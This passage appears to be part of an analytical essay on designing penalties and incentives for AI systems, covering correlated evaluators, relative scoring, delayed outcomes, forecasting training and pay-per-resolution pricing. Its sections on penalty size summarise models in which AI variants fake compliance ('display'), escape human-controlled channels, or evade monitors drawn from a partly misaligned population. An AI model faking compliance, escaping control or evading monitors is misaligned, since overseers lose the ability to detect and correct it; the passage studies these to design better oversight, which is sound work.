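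Copies that talk to one another may also become less independent. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) set up groups of eight agents that were identical except for a private briefing document. The agents spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget, and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. With the main model, agents that had talked changed their answers more than agents with the same briefings that had not. Within groups, the correlation of these changes ranged from slightly below zero to 0.129, depending on the budget topic and experimental condition. At 0.129, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. The questionnaire was unrelated to the budget, and task success could be more or less correlated than personality scores. When judging whether a group of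 agents does good work, it is still safer to count the group as one observation, as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

The checkers that decide whether a result is good also make correlated errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic scoring of language models. One study found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Another found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same question, which makes the eight verdicts worth fewer than two independent ones. Some of that correlation may only reflect how hard the questions were.

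### Scoring systems against their peers

Comparing systems that were exposed to the same luck can remove its effect from their scores. If two systems handle complaints during the same outage, both will do badly, but the difference between their scores still shows which is better. Peas do something similar when they penalise a mediocre strain of root bacteria only when a better one is present.

Comparing a system's score with its peers' scores removes more noise when more of the luck is shared. Suppose conditions that affect every system give monthly scores a standard deviation of 4 points, and each system's own luck independently contributes a standard deviation of 3 points. The total standard deviation is then 5 points. Subtracting the average score of nine peers reduces it to 3.2 points, but subtracting a single peer's score reduces it only to 4.2, because that peer has its own luck too.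 If individual luck caused more of the variation than shared conditions did, subtracting a single peer's score would make the measure noisier.

AI developers already use peer scoring in training. In group relative policy optimisation, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's score depends on how far it is above or below the group's average. A hard problem therefore doesn't count against the model. But Gupta and Joshi note that the model learns nothing when every attempt in a group receives the same reward.

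Deployed systems have a similar problem, because subtracting the average removes shared faults as well as shared luck. If all the peers run on one underlying model, a flaw in that model lowers every score equally, so it leads to no penalty. In his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) notes that comparing agents who work together can damage their cooperation or lead them to collude. He also warns against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, since the executives should consider those prices when they invest. Similarly, an AI system that chooses when to buy electricity should bear some of the consequences of prices it could have anticipated.

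### Which results belong in a contract

The informativeness principle is the standard justification for basing a company's penalty partly on how well its competitors' systems perform, even though the company has no control over them. Holmström set out the principle in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). Moral hazard is the problem of motivating an agent whose effort the principal, the person paying for the work, cannot observe. Under this principle, an additional signal improves the contract if, and only if, it adds information about what the agent did, given the signals already in the contract. A competitor's score adds such information because it helps to show how much of the company's own score was luck.

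Burglary insurance shows what the principle excludes. Suppose a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes. The homeowner should then pay the same amount after any burglary, and the insurer should pay the rest. Similarly, an AI agent's carelessness might determine whether it deletes a database, while chance determines which one. A penalty meant to make the agent's operator more careful should then depend on the deletion and not on the data's value, though how much to compensate the data's owner is a separate question.

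A very noisy signal can still add information, so noise alone is no reason to ignore it. However, the informativeness principle addresses only whether a signal has any value, not the cost of collecting it. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that a leading textbook counts the principle among the few general results in the field. As the title suggests, the original version relied on the first-order approach, a mathematical shortcut that checks only whether the agent would gain from a small change in effort.

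The weight a result deserves depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under good and bad work. If 80% and 90% systems are equally common, a system that resolves 19 of 25 complaints is about seven times as likely to be an 80% system as a 90% one. For a system that resolves 21, the ratio is only about 1.35, yet a cut-off at 85% treats the two results alike. In Holmström's model, the best contract moves further from flat pay as the evidence becomes stronger. By this reasoning, the company should slightly reduce the workload of the system that resolved 21 complaints and greatly reduce that of the system that resolved 19.

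### When noise should weaken the incentive

Paying for results exposes whoever receives the money to luck. Holmström works out the consequences for a simple contract, a fixed fee plus a share α of the measured result. The result equals the agent's effort plus random noise with variance *v*. The agent increases its effort until a little more would cost it as much as it would earn, so a larger share leads to more effort. But a larger share also makes the agent's income less certain. If *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, that uncertainty is as bad for it as losing ½*r*α²*v* in cash, and the principal has to make up the difference or the agent will refuse the contract. Weighing the extra effort against the cost of the risk gives the best share:

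α* = 1/(1 + *rvk*)

Here *k* is the rate at which additional effort becomes more costly. Without noise the best share is 1, so the agent receives the full value of any improvement and bears the full loss from any shortfall. If *rvk* equals 1, the best share is 0.5. More measurement also justifies a stronger incentive, because averaging over four times as many independent tasks would reduce the variance to a quarter and raise the best share to 0.8.

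The assumption of risk aversion fits many of the firms behind AI systems. A small developer with one large customer might not survive a run of bad luck, so it would ask for a higher fixed fee or turn the contract down. The assumption fits a large firm less well, because good and bad luck average out over its thousands of customers.

The assumption of risk aversion does not suit a model in training. A model has no income to protect, and standard training adjusts its weights to raise its average reward, whatever the variance. Its risk aversion, *r*, is therefore zero, and the formula gives a share of 1 however noisy the results are. Holmström's 1979 paper assumes risk aversion because moral hazard is avoidable when the agent is indifferent to risk. Noise in training is a reason to collect more results, but the formula gives no reason to make the training penalty milder.

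*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how random scoring errors affect group relative training. If the checker fails a proportion *a* of good answers and passes a proportion *b* of bad ones, the direction of learning in this theoretical model depends only on *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*. When *J* is positive, errors slow learning, but bad answers eventually disappear. When *J* is zero, the language model drifts, and when *J* is negative, it learns to give bad answers. A checker with the same error rates as the 25-complaint test, 20% and 27%, has a *J* of 0.53, so training would still go in the right direction at roughly half the speed. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs, learning did reverse once the two error rates added up to more than 1.

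Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) corrupted the results of unit tests, which are short programs that check code. The model's best average score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5% and 0.869 with both at 30%. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

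The tolerance varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. When the amount of training is fixed, slower learning can also leave the model worse at the end. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more damaging than these random ones, even when they are rare at first.

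### How weak a penalty can be

Selection can work without a contract or training, but the penalty still has to outweigh the gain from bad behaviour. Mohseni's condition compares the share of resources each variant keeps. An aligned variant gives people a share *x* and keeps 1 − *x*. A misaligned one gives nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and take a fraction *s*, so it keeps 1 − *sq* on average. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, misaligned ones spread when 1 − *sq* > 1 − *x*, or equivalently when *sq* < *x*.

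A penalty can remove at most all of a variant's resources, so *s* cannot exceed 1. If monitors catch misaligned variants less often than *x*, no penalty is severe enough. If *x* is a tenth, they have to catch at least one misaligned variant in ten, even if they shut down every one they catch.

The condition leaves out false alarms. If monitors also penalise a proportion *f* of aligned variants, these keep (1 − *x*)(1 − *sf*) on average, and the smallest effective penalty rises from *x*/*q* to *x*/(*q* − *f*(1 − *x*)), because false alarms make good behaviour less worthwhile. When *x* is a tenth and monitors are as accurate as the 25-complaint test, it rises from 14% to 18% of a variant's resources. With the accuracy of the 100-complaint test, it is 12%.

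Mohseni also considers monitors drawn from the same population of AI systems. If a share *z* of the population is misaligned, the chance of detection falls from *q*₀ to *q*₀(1 − *z*), which creates a tipping point at *z* = 1 − *x*/(*sq*₀). Suppose aligned variants give up a tenth of their resources, the penalty removes half of a variant's resources, and monitors would catch half of the misaligned variants in an otherwise aligned population. Misaligned variants then die out if they make up less than 60% of the population and take over if they make up more. Halving the penalty lowers the tipping point to 20%. 
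Removing all of a variant's resources raises it only to 80%, so Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population.

The result depends on growth following resources. If customers or developers copy systems for other reasons, such as price or habit, the result could weaken or reverse. It also assumes that avoiding detection takes no resources and that a stronger penalty doesn't change *q*. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohseni argues that more capable systems may become harder to detect, in which case a penalty that is sufficient today could later be too small.

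### How severe a penalty can be

In his lecture, Holmström explains an argument by the economist James Mirrlees for using the most severe penalty available. When noise follows a normal distribution, extremely bad results are overwhelming evidence of low effort. A principal can therefore set a very lenient standard and impose a terrible penalty on anyone who falls below it. An agent who works hard almost never suffers the penalty, and the threat still prevents slacking.

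In the complaints example, the company might penalise only systems that resolve 15 or fewer of 25 complaints. A good system would score this low in fewer than one in 10,000 tests, and a bad one in 1.7% of them. A business that feared ruin might respond to a 1.7% risk, but under selection the largest possible penalty is the loss of all growth, so bad systems would lose only 1.7% of their growth on average. If good behaviour reduces growth by a tenth, bad systems would still spread under Mohseni's condition.

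Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It assumes no limit to how much the agent can suffer, and it assumes that the agent chooses its effort once, before seeing any results. But a salesperson with a monthly target can watch her progress and move sales from one month to the next to meet the target. Paying her at a constant rate per sale removes the reason to do this.

Lo and Zhao find a different limit on severity, which arises because systems can avoid a penalty without behaving well. They add two types to their model of self-directed and helpful systems, and now call the helpful ones compliant. A display system serves itself but gives up some of its payoff to look compliant. An escape system gives up some of its payoff to spread outside the channels that people control. Each instance passes its type on to its copies. People misjudge both self-directed and compliant systems with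 probability *e*.

Let π be the fraction of its copies that a penalised system loses, and let *c*, *d* and *h* be the costs of compliance, display and escape. Relative to a system that pays no cost and receives no penalty, the four types grow by these factors:

- self-directed: 1 − (1 − *e*)π
- compliant: (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*π)
- display: 1 − *d*
- escape: 1 − *h*

Compliance grows faster than self-direction if π is greater than *c*/(1 − 2*e* + *ce*). This lower limit on the penalty rises as people make more mistakes. The penalty also has an upper limit because people sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake, whereas display and escape systems always avoid the penalty. If *d* is the smaller of the two avoidance costs, compliance grows faster than both only if π is less than (*d* − *c*)/(*e*(1 − *c*)).

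Lo and Zhao illustrate these limits with compliance at a cost of 0.10, display at 0.15, escape at 0.20 and a misclassification rate of 10%. Compliance then wins only if the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556:

| Growth factor | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
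| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Fastest-growing type | self-directed | compliant | display |

As the misclassification rate *e* rises, the lower limit on the penalty rises and the upper limit falls. With the same parameter values, they meet when 0.10/(1 − 1.9*e*) = 0.05/(0.9*e*), or at an *e* of about 0.27. If people misjudge more than 27% of systems, no penalty makes compliance the fastest-growing type. At 20%, the range of penalties that work is narrow, from about 0.16 to 0.28. Below about 5.6%, there is no upper limit, and compliance grows fastest even if penalised systems lose all their copies.

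Lo and Zhao use one error rate for both kinds of mistake, but the upper limit on the penalty depends only on how often people penalise compliant systems. Suppose we keep the same costs but use the error rates of the complaints test. After 25 complaints, with the cut-off at 85%, the penalty has to be between about 0.18 and 0.27. After 100 complaints, any penalty above about 0.12 works. With only 25 complaints, lowering the cut-off to 80% also removes the upper limit, but the penalty then has to be at least 0.22 because half of the bad systems pass. A lenient standard with a fairly severe penalty can therefore work better than a strict standard with a mild one. This is a modest version of what Mirrlees found.

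The range also widens if the cost of faking is higher. If the cost of display were 0.20, the same as escape, the range would have no upper limit at a misclassification rate of 10%, and it would close at about 36% instead of 27%. If display cost less than compliance, no penalty would work, however accurate the judgements were. Real outcomes are useful here because they are often harder to fake than a good impression, with nitrogen as the extreme case.

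These limits depend on strong assumptions. Lo and Zhao leave out rewards for good behaviour and shocks that hit many systems at once. They assume that display always works and takes a fixed amount of effort, although in practice evaluators might learn to recognise it, or systems might find easier ways to do it. They also assume that systems don't learn or change type.

The growth factors also depend on mistakes averaging out across a system's many copies. If people judged all copies of a model together, a single mistake would penalise all of them. A 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves only 75% of the original copies, so large swings reduce long-run growth even when they average zero. With the same costs and a 10% misclassification rate, judging all copies together would lower the upper limit from 0.556 to about 0.43 and leave the lower limit almost unchanged. Correlation between copies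 therefore reduces both how severe a penalty can be and how much evidence supports it.

Even a well-chosen penalty works only while it remains in force. Lo and Zhao consider the case where people stop penalising self-directed systems and no longer favour compliant ones in any other way. If compliance reduces growth by 5% per generation, they calculate that the ratio of compliant to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations.

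## Delayed outcomes and the early signs used in their place

A penalty of the right size, based on an accurate signal, can still do little if the outcome comes too late. Suppose a bank buys an AI system to decide on loan applications. A borrower who can't afford a loan may keep up the repayments for a year or two before defaulting, so the bank is slow to learn which approvals were mistakes.

The bank can trace a default to a particular approval, but that approval depended on many smaller steps, such as how the system read the payslips and which expenses it asked about. If *n* steps contribute equally and independently to the variation in results, each accounts for only 1/*n* of it, so the number of results needed to detect one step's effect grows in proportion to *n*. By the usual statistical standards, the bank would need about 80 results if each decision had 10 steps and about 800 if it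 had 100. Delay makes this harder because it leaves time for events the system could not have foreseen, such as the borrower losing a job or getting divorced.

By the time the defaults arrive, the bank may also have replaced the system. Penalising a retired model achieves nothing, though the results can still count against its developer, whose newer models may share its faults. Worse systems also keep spreading until the penalty arrives. If good behaviour reduces growth by a tenth per generation, as in the earlier examples, a penalty that arrives after ten generations has to remove 65% of the bad systems just to restore the original ratio of bad to good, and one that arrives after twenty has to remove 88%.

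The vendor received its fee long ago, and a distant loss worries it less than an immediate one. To a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year, losing $100 in five years is as bad as losing $62 today. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the firm will have closed by then, the threat is only as bad as losing $41 today.

### Deferred payment, clawback and bonds

Customers can make part of the vendor's payment depend on the late result. Suppose the bank pays $1,000 for a batch of loan decisions and wants the vendor to lose $300 if the batch turns out badly after two years. Under deferred payment, the bank pays $700 now and the remaining $300 after two years if the loans have done well. Under a clawback, it pays the full $1,000 now and can demand $300 back if the loans do badly. Under a bond, the vendor deposits $300 with a third party before starting work and recovers the deposit if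 the loans do well.

Ignoring interest, a bad batch should cost the vendor $300 in every case, but it matters who holds the money during the wait. With a clawback, the vendor holds it and may spend it, go bankrupt or fight the claim in court. If the bank has only a 60% chance of recovering the money, the vendor's expected loss falls to $180. Deferred payment removes that risk, but it lets the bank save $300 by declaring a good batch bad. A bond protects both sides if someone independent judges the result. It can also exceed the price of the work, which is the most a vendor can lose through deferred payment or a clawback. However, a small developer may not have the cash for a large bond, and the customer has to rely on liability law for damage far above any bond.

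All of these arrangements are common outside AI. Builders' clients often hold back part of the price until defects have had time to appear, and some also ask for a bond. In 2015 British regulators began requiring banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years.

None of them works directly on a model, because a model has no money. Deferred payment has the closest equivalent in training, where the developer stores a record of what the model did, waits for the result, and only then uses the record to adjust the weights. A developer can also keep a new model on a small share of the work until the results of its early work are known. This affects the model through selection.

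The equivalent of a clawback would be to restore an earlier version of the weights after discovering that the model had not deserved its rewards, but this would also erase anything useful the model had learned since. A bond would work only if the model had assets and wanted to keep them, as in the AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose. For now, then, deferred scoring is the most practical way to make a late result affect a model.

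Deferred scoring becomes less useful as the delay grows, because the model keeps training in the meantime. After a day the model has barely changed, but after a year it may no longer make decisions of that kind, so correcting them teaches it little. Some researchers also prefer not to reward distant results at all, because doing so can encourage a model to plan far ahead.

### Training on forecasts after the event

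In forecasting, AI models have been successfully trained on real-world results that arrive late. Forecasters commonly measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

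The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. Given enough forecasts, a person who knows nothing about meteorology can therefore use the score to judge a weather forecaster.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoided waiting for results by training a model on recent events whose outcomes were already public. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, news articles published before a cut-off date and asked how likely some event was to happen after that date. The events came after the model's original training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. A separate AI model used later news to decide whether each event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so they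 could not influence its verdict.

The training set contained 5,120 yes-or-no questions, with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and results due a few days to several weeks later. Turtel and colleagues rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For a forecast of 80%, this is −0.22 if the event occurs and −1.61 if it does not. A forecast of 99% that turns out wrong scores −4.61, so the penalty for misplaced confidence is much steeper than under the Brier score, which is never worse than 1.

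For each event, the model made four forecasts, and training strengthened the reasoning behind those that scored above the group's average. It gave every word of that reasoning the same credit, whether or not the word contributed to the forecast. Comparing forecasts within the group removes only some of the effect of luck. If an event with a true chance of 10% occurs, the forecast that most overestimated the chance gets the best score. Such errors average out only over many events.

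Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and on 500 automatically generated ones. On the Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities it gave and how often the events occurred, fell from 22 percentage points to 10. On the generated questions, the Brier score improved by 19%, and the calibration error fell from 17 points to 6. A model with seven times as many parameters but without this training scored worse on the Metaculus questions, at 0.211.

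However, the untrained model was hardly better than always answering 50% by its Brier score of 0.247, and slightly worse than that by its logarithmic score. Much of the improvement may also have come from correcting overconfidence. A calibration error of 0.22 adds at least about 0.05 (its square) to the Brier score, so better calibration alone could account for most of the 0.07 gain. Better calibration still makes forecasts more useful, but it does not necessarily mean the model learned more about the world.

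Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models in *FutureWorld* to predict events that had not yet happened. They argue that a model trained on a fixed set of articles never learns what to search for. At 8 p.m. each day, their system prepared 500 questions about the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature would fall within a certain range. The model had to search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the system stored the model's searches, reasoning and answer. Half an hour after the next evening's questions went out, the system looked up the outcomes, assigned rewards based on the Brier score, and updated the model.

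Han and colleagues trained three small open-weight models in this way for eight days. They tested the original models and the versions saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over successive days. The trained models also did better on questions that asked for a number or a choice from a list, although they had been trained only on yes-or-no questions.

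Part of this gain may have come from finding other people's forecasts. The models could search prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the odds are often good estimates. Han and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but did not measure it. Finding reliable odds is a useful skill, but it would help less with questions nobody had bet on.

Even with a delay of one day, the system found no answer at the scheduled hour for an average of 36% of questions over five days of observation. Either the event had been rescheduled or the website had not yet published the result. Han and colleagues dropped these questions from training and left longer delays for future work.

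Dropping late results can distort a sanction as well as waste information. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 of 100 jobs. Every success is clear by the deadline, but half of the failures appear only later. A customer who ignores unsettled jobs will see 90 successes and 5 failures, a failure rate of about 5%. The customer would then penalize the vendor less for slow failures than for quick ones, even if the slow ones did more damage.

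AI forecasters have also improved greatly against human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals' average lead per question fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 that summer. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system, and a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points.

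These results show how well AI systems can forecast, but not how much of that skill came from training on results. They also come mostly from questions that are settled quickly. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported that AI systems had likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it concedes that its sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that Metaculus's short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Nobody can yet know how well today's systems will forecast questions that take ten years to settle.

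Forecasting is unusually well suited to delayed sanctions. People can write a question so that almost everyone will later agree on the answer, and Han and colleagues filtered out questions that public evidence could not settle. Forecasters also rarely affect the events they predict. The weather in Dallas is the same whatever a model predicts, so Turtel and colleagues could have a model forecast events that had already happened and score it against the real outcomes.

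A bank can't replay loan decisions so easily. If the old system refused an applicant, nobody knows whether that person would have repaid, so the bank can't use that case to score a new system that would have approved the loan. If an AI system runs a project instead of predicting its success, the outcome depends on the system's decisions. Even forecasting loses this advantage when people act on the forecast. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money.

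### When an early sign can stand in for the outcome

If waiting for the outcome is impractical, people can base the sanction on a surrogate, which is an early sign of the outcome. The bank might count missed payments in the first six months, because borrowers who miss early payments are more likely to default. But a surrogate can predict the outcome well and still be a bad basis for a sanction.

The loan system could reduce early missed payments by recommending loans with very low instalments in the first year and much higher ones later. Borrowers would then look reliable for six months and default in the third year. Early missed payments predicted defaults well under the old loans, but under the new ones the higher later instalments would cause defaults without causing early missed payments.

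For a surrogate to be valid, the action must affect the final outcome only through the surrogate. In statistical terms, if *A* is the action, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, then

P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

In other words, once someone knows the surrogate, learning which action the system took does not change the chance of a good outcome. The loan example fails this condition because a borrower who has missed no payments is more likely to default later if the first year's instalments were artificially low.

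In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that patients who took some of these drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. Those drugs had harmful effects that doctors could not detect by tracking irregular heartbeats.

The nitrogen that legumes receive from their root bacteria nearly meets the condition, but it doesn't reflect how much carbon the bacteria use.

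Testing the condition requires cases where both the surrogate and the final outcome are known. The bank could compare old loans with the same early payment record and check whether default rates depended on which system approved them. But this tests only what past systems did. A new system may prevent early missed payments in a way no earlier system did, and the old records would not show how that affects defaults.

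### Paying AI customer service by the resolved case

Some AI vendors already charge by results, and those results are often early signs used in place of later outcomes. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI has begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. OpenAI has not announced the arrangement, and TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* notes that the customers, terms and prices are unknown.

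As TNW explains, a customer who pays by the amount of text a model processes also pays for its failures, while under payment by result the vendor bears that cost. The vendor must then charge enough per success to cover its failed attempts. If an attempt costs it 30 cents and half of its attempts succeed, it must charge at least 60 cents per success to break even. A vendor with a less reliable agent must charge more, so the price gives even a buyer who cannot judge the agent's work some indication of its quality. This works only if vendors define success in the same way.

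In customer service, the outcome that matters is whether the customer's problem is solved. Only the customer knows that, and they have usually left by the time anyone records the outcome. Vendors therefore rely heavily on the customer's silence as a sign that the problem is solved. CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent* quotes the consultant Bill Staikos, who asks who decides what counts as resolved when a customer gives up or leaves unhappy.

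Intercom, a company that sells customer service software, charges $0.99 for each case that its agent Fin resolves. Its help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes* by Sher, counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the latter an assumed resolution, and the page states that Intercom charges for it even if the customer left frustrated. When Fin runs on another company's help desk, an assumed resolution requires 24 hours without a reply, according to Fin's pricing page.

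Intercom does not charge if Fin detects the customer's frustration and passes them to a person, or if Fin's last message was a question that the customer never answered. It also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This small clawback does not cover a customer who phones instead or moves to a competitor.

Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin reports how Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, defined a resolution. A case counts as resolved after two hours of silence in a chat, or ten minutes on a voice call, if the conversation has enough messages and the customer neither gives feedback nor asks for a person. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that "we have no visibility into why or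 what they do next".

Under the billing tiers it introduced in May 2026, Zendesk waits for 72 hours without a follow-up, then uses a language model to assess whether the conversation resolved the customer's request. Zendesk charges for cases assessed as resolved and counts the rest as "contained resolutions", which are free. This rule is stricter than the one described in *AI成果計價遇測量困境 業界籲建立明確標準* (葉, 2026), an article on the difficulty of pricing AI by results, which reported in August 2026 that Zendesk treats 72 hours of silence as a resolution.

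The report fits some of Zendesk's older rules better. Under Zendesk's August 2024 pricing, conversations with its bots already needed both 72 hours of silence and an AI check to count as resolved. For some automatic replies to support requests, however, 72 hours without a reply from the customer or the staff was enough. In a discussion on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a staff member defended counting cases after 72 hours of silence, partly by saying that more than 90% of requests are resolved within that time. That figure covers all requests, including those that people answered. To justify the rule, Zendesk would need to know how many of the requests that went silent for 72 hours were resolved.

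The current rules therefore treat a silent customer quite differently:

| Service | Silence before a case can count as resolved | What else the vendor considers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin within Intercom | No fixed period stated | Whether the customer returns to the conversation | $0.99 |
| Fin on other help desks | 24 hours | Whether the customer returns to the conversation | $0.99 |
| Salesforce Help Agent | 2 hours in chat, 10 minutes by voice | Length of conversation, feedback and requests for a person | $2 |
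| Zendesk | 72 hours | A language model's verdict on the conversation | About $1.20 to $1.50 for bulk buyers, according to TNW |

Paying when customers go silent can favour a worse agent. Suppose a company tries two agents on 100 customers each, at $0.99 per resolution. The better agent solves 60 problems, and 54 of those customers leave satisfied while 6 ask a further question. Of the other 40 customers, 10 give up and 30 ask for a person. The vendor bills for the 54 who leave satisfied and the 10 who give up, and earns about $63.

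The worse agent solves only 50 problems, and 45 of those customers leave satisfied. But it makes the option to speak to a person hard to find, so 30 of the other 50 customers give up. The vendor bills for these 75 cases and earns about $74, although the agent solved fewer problems. Silence fails as a surrogate here because its meaning depends on what the agent did. When a customer goes silent, the chance that the agent solved the problem is 84% for the better agent but only 60% for the worse one.

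There is little public evidence of how often this happens. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's customer forum, the user bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of cases. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of those, leaving 7 resolved (17.5%). This is one dissatisfied customer's judgement of very few cases, so it is weak evidence of Fin's usual performance.

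The same discussion shows that small details of the definition can determine whether a company has to pay. Intercom had announced at an event that it would not bill for a case if a member of the customer's staff replied after Fin, but it later withdrew the statement as a mistake. A company can therefore pay for an AI resolution even when its own employee finished the job, as long as the person with the problem had not asked for more help.

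Zendesk's AI check should catch some customers who give up, such as one whose last message was angry or who received an irrelevant answer. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar check by a language model. But a model that reads only the conversation can evaluate the agent's output, not what happened afterward. If an agent promises a refund within five days and the refund never arrives, the conversation still looks like a success. The vendor also has a financial interest in how strict the check is.

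Other billable results have the same weakness. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* says that Sierra and each client agree on the criteria in advance, and that a billable result can be persuading a customer not to cancel. That customer may still cancel a month later. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a potential buyer as meeting a client's criteria and passes the buyer on, but $0.99 when Fin rules the buyer out. The charge does not depend on whether the buyer ever spends money, so Intercom earns about ten times as much from a doubtful lead if Fin accepts it.

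A buyer can correct for this without tracking every case. It could ask a random sample of the customers who went silent whether their problem had gone away, and pay for only the share of silent cases matching the share who said yes. With 200 replies and a true rate of 60%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. In the example with two agents, the vendor's income would fall to about $45 from the worse agent and about $53 from the better one, so the vendor would earn more by solving more problems. The estimate could still be biased if satisfied and unhappy customers replied at different rates.

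The buyer could also defer part of each payment for a month and withhold it if the customer got in touch again about the same problem through any channel. This would catch slower failures, such as the missing refund, but would still miss customers who had given up on getting help.

TNW points out that success is harder to define for the longer tasks OpenAI wants its agents to do, because deciding whether such a task is complete often takes judgement. A customer who asks support for a refund can at least say whether it arrived. If an agent rewrites a company's accounting software, nobody may know whether it works properly until the next audit, so payment on delivery would depend on how finished the work looked.

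## Rare and catastrophic outcomes

Outcomes are less useful for judging the risk of disaster than the risk of loan default. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but even a dangerous system will usually go out of use before it causes a disaster. If an AI agent has managed a company's servers for a year without deleting anything important, it may be safe, or it may have a fault that only a rare combination of events would trigger. The clean record does limit how dangerous the agent could plausibly be, and a short calculation shows by how much.

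Suppose each job has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and the jobs are independent. The chance of finishing *n* jobs without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 jobs without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 jobs it is about 0.1%.

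Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who may assume that a complication they have never seen doesn't happen. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death could still have a death rate of nearly 10%.

The bound also depends on the jobs being independent and typical of future work. Many copies of one agent doing the same task on the same day provide far fewer independent trials than there are copies. A record of work under normal conditions, however long, also doesn't show how the agent will behave during a power cut.

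### How many miles a driverless car needs

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. For the upper bound to fall to that rate, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

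This is the minimum. If the cars cause one death along the way, the same standard of proof requires about 435 million miles, and after two deaths it requires about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more ambitious claims and less severe outcomes:

| What the record should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
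| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

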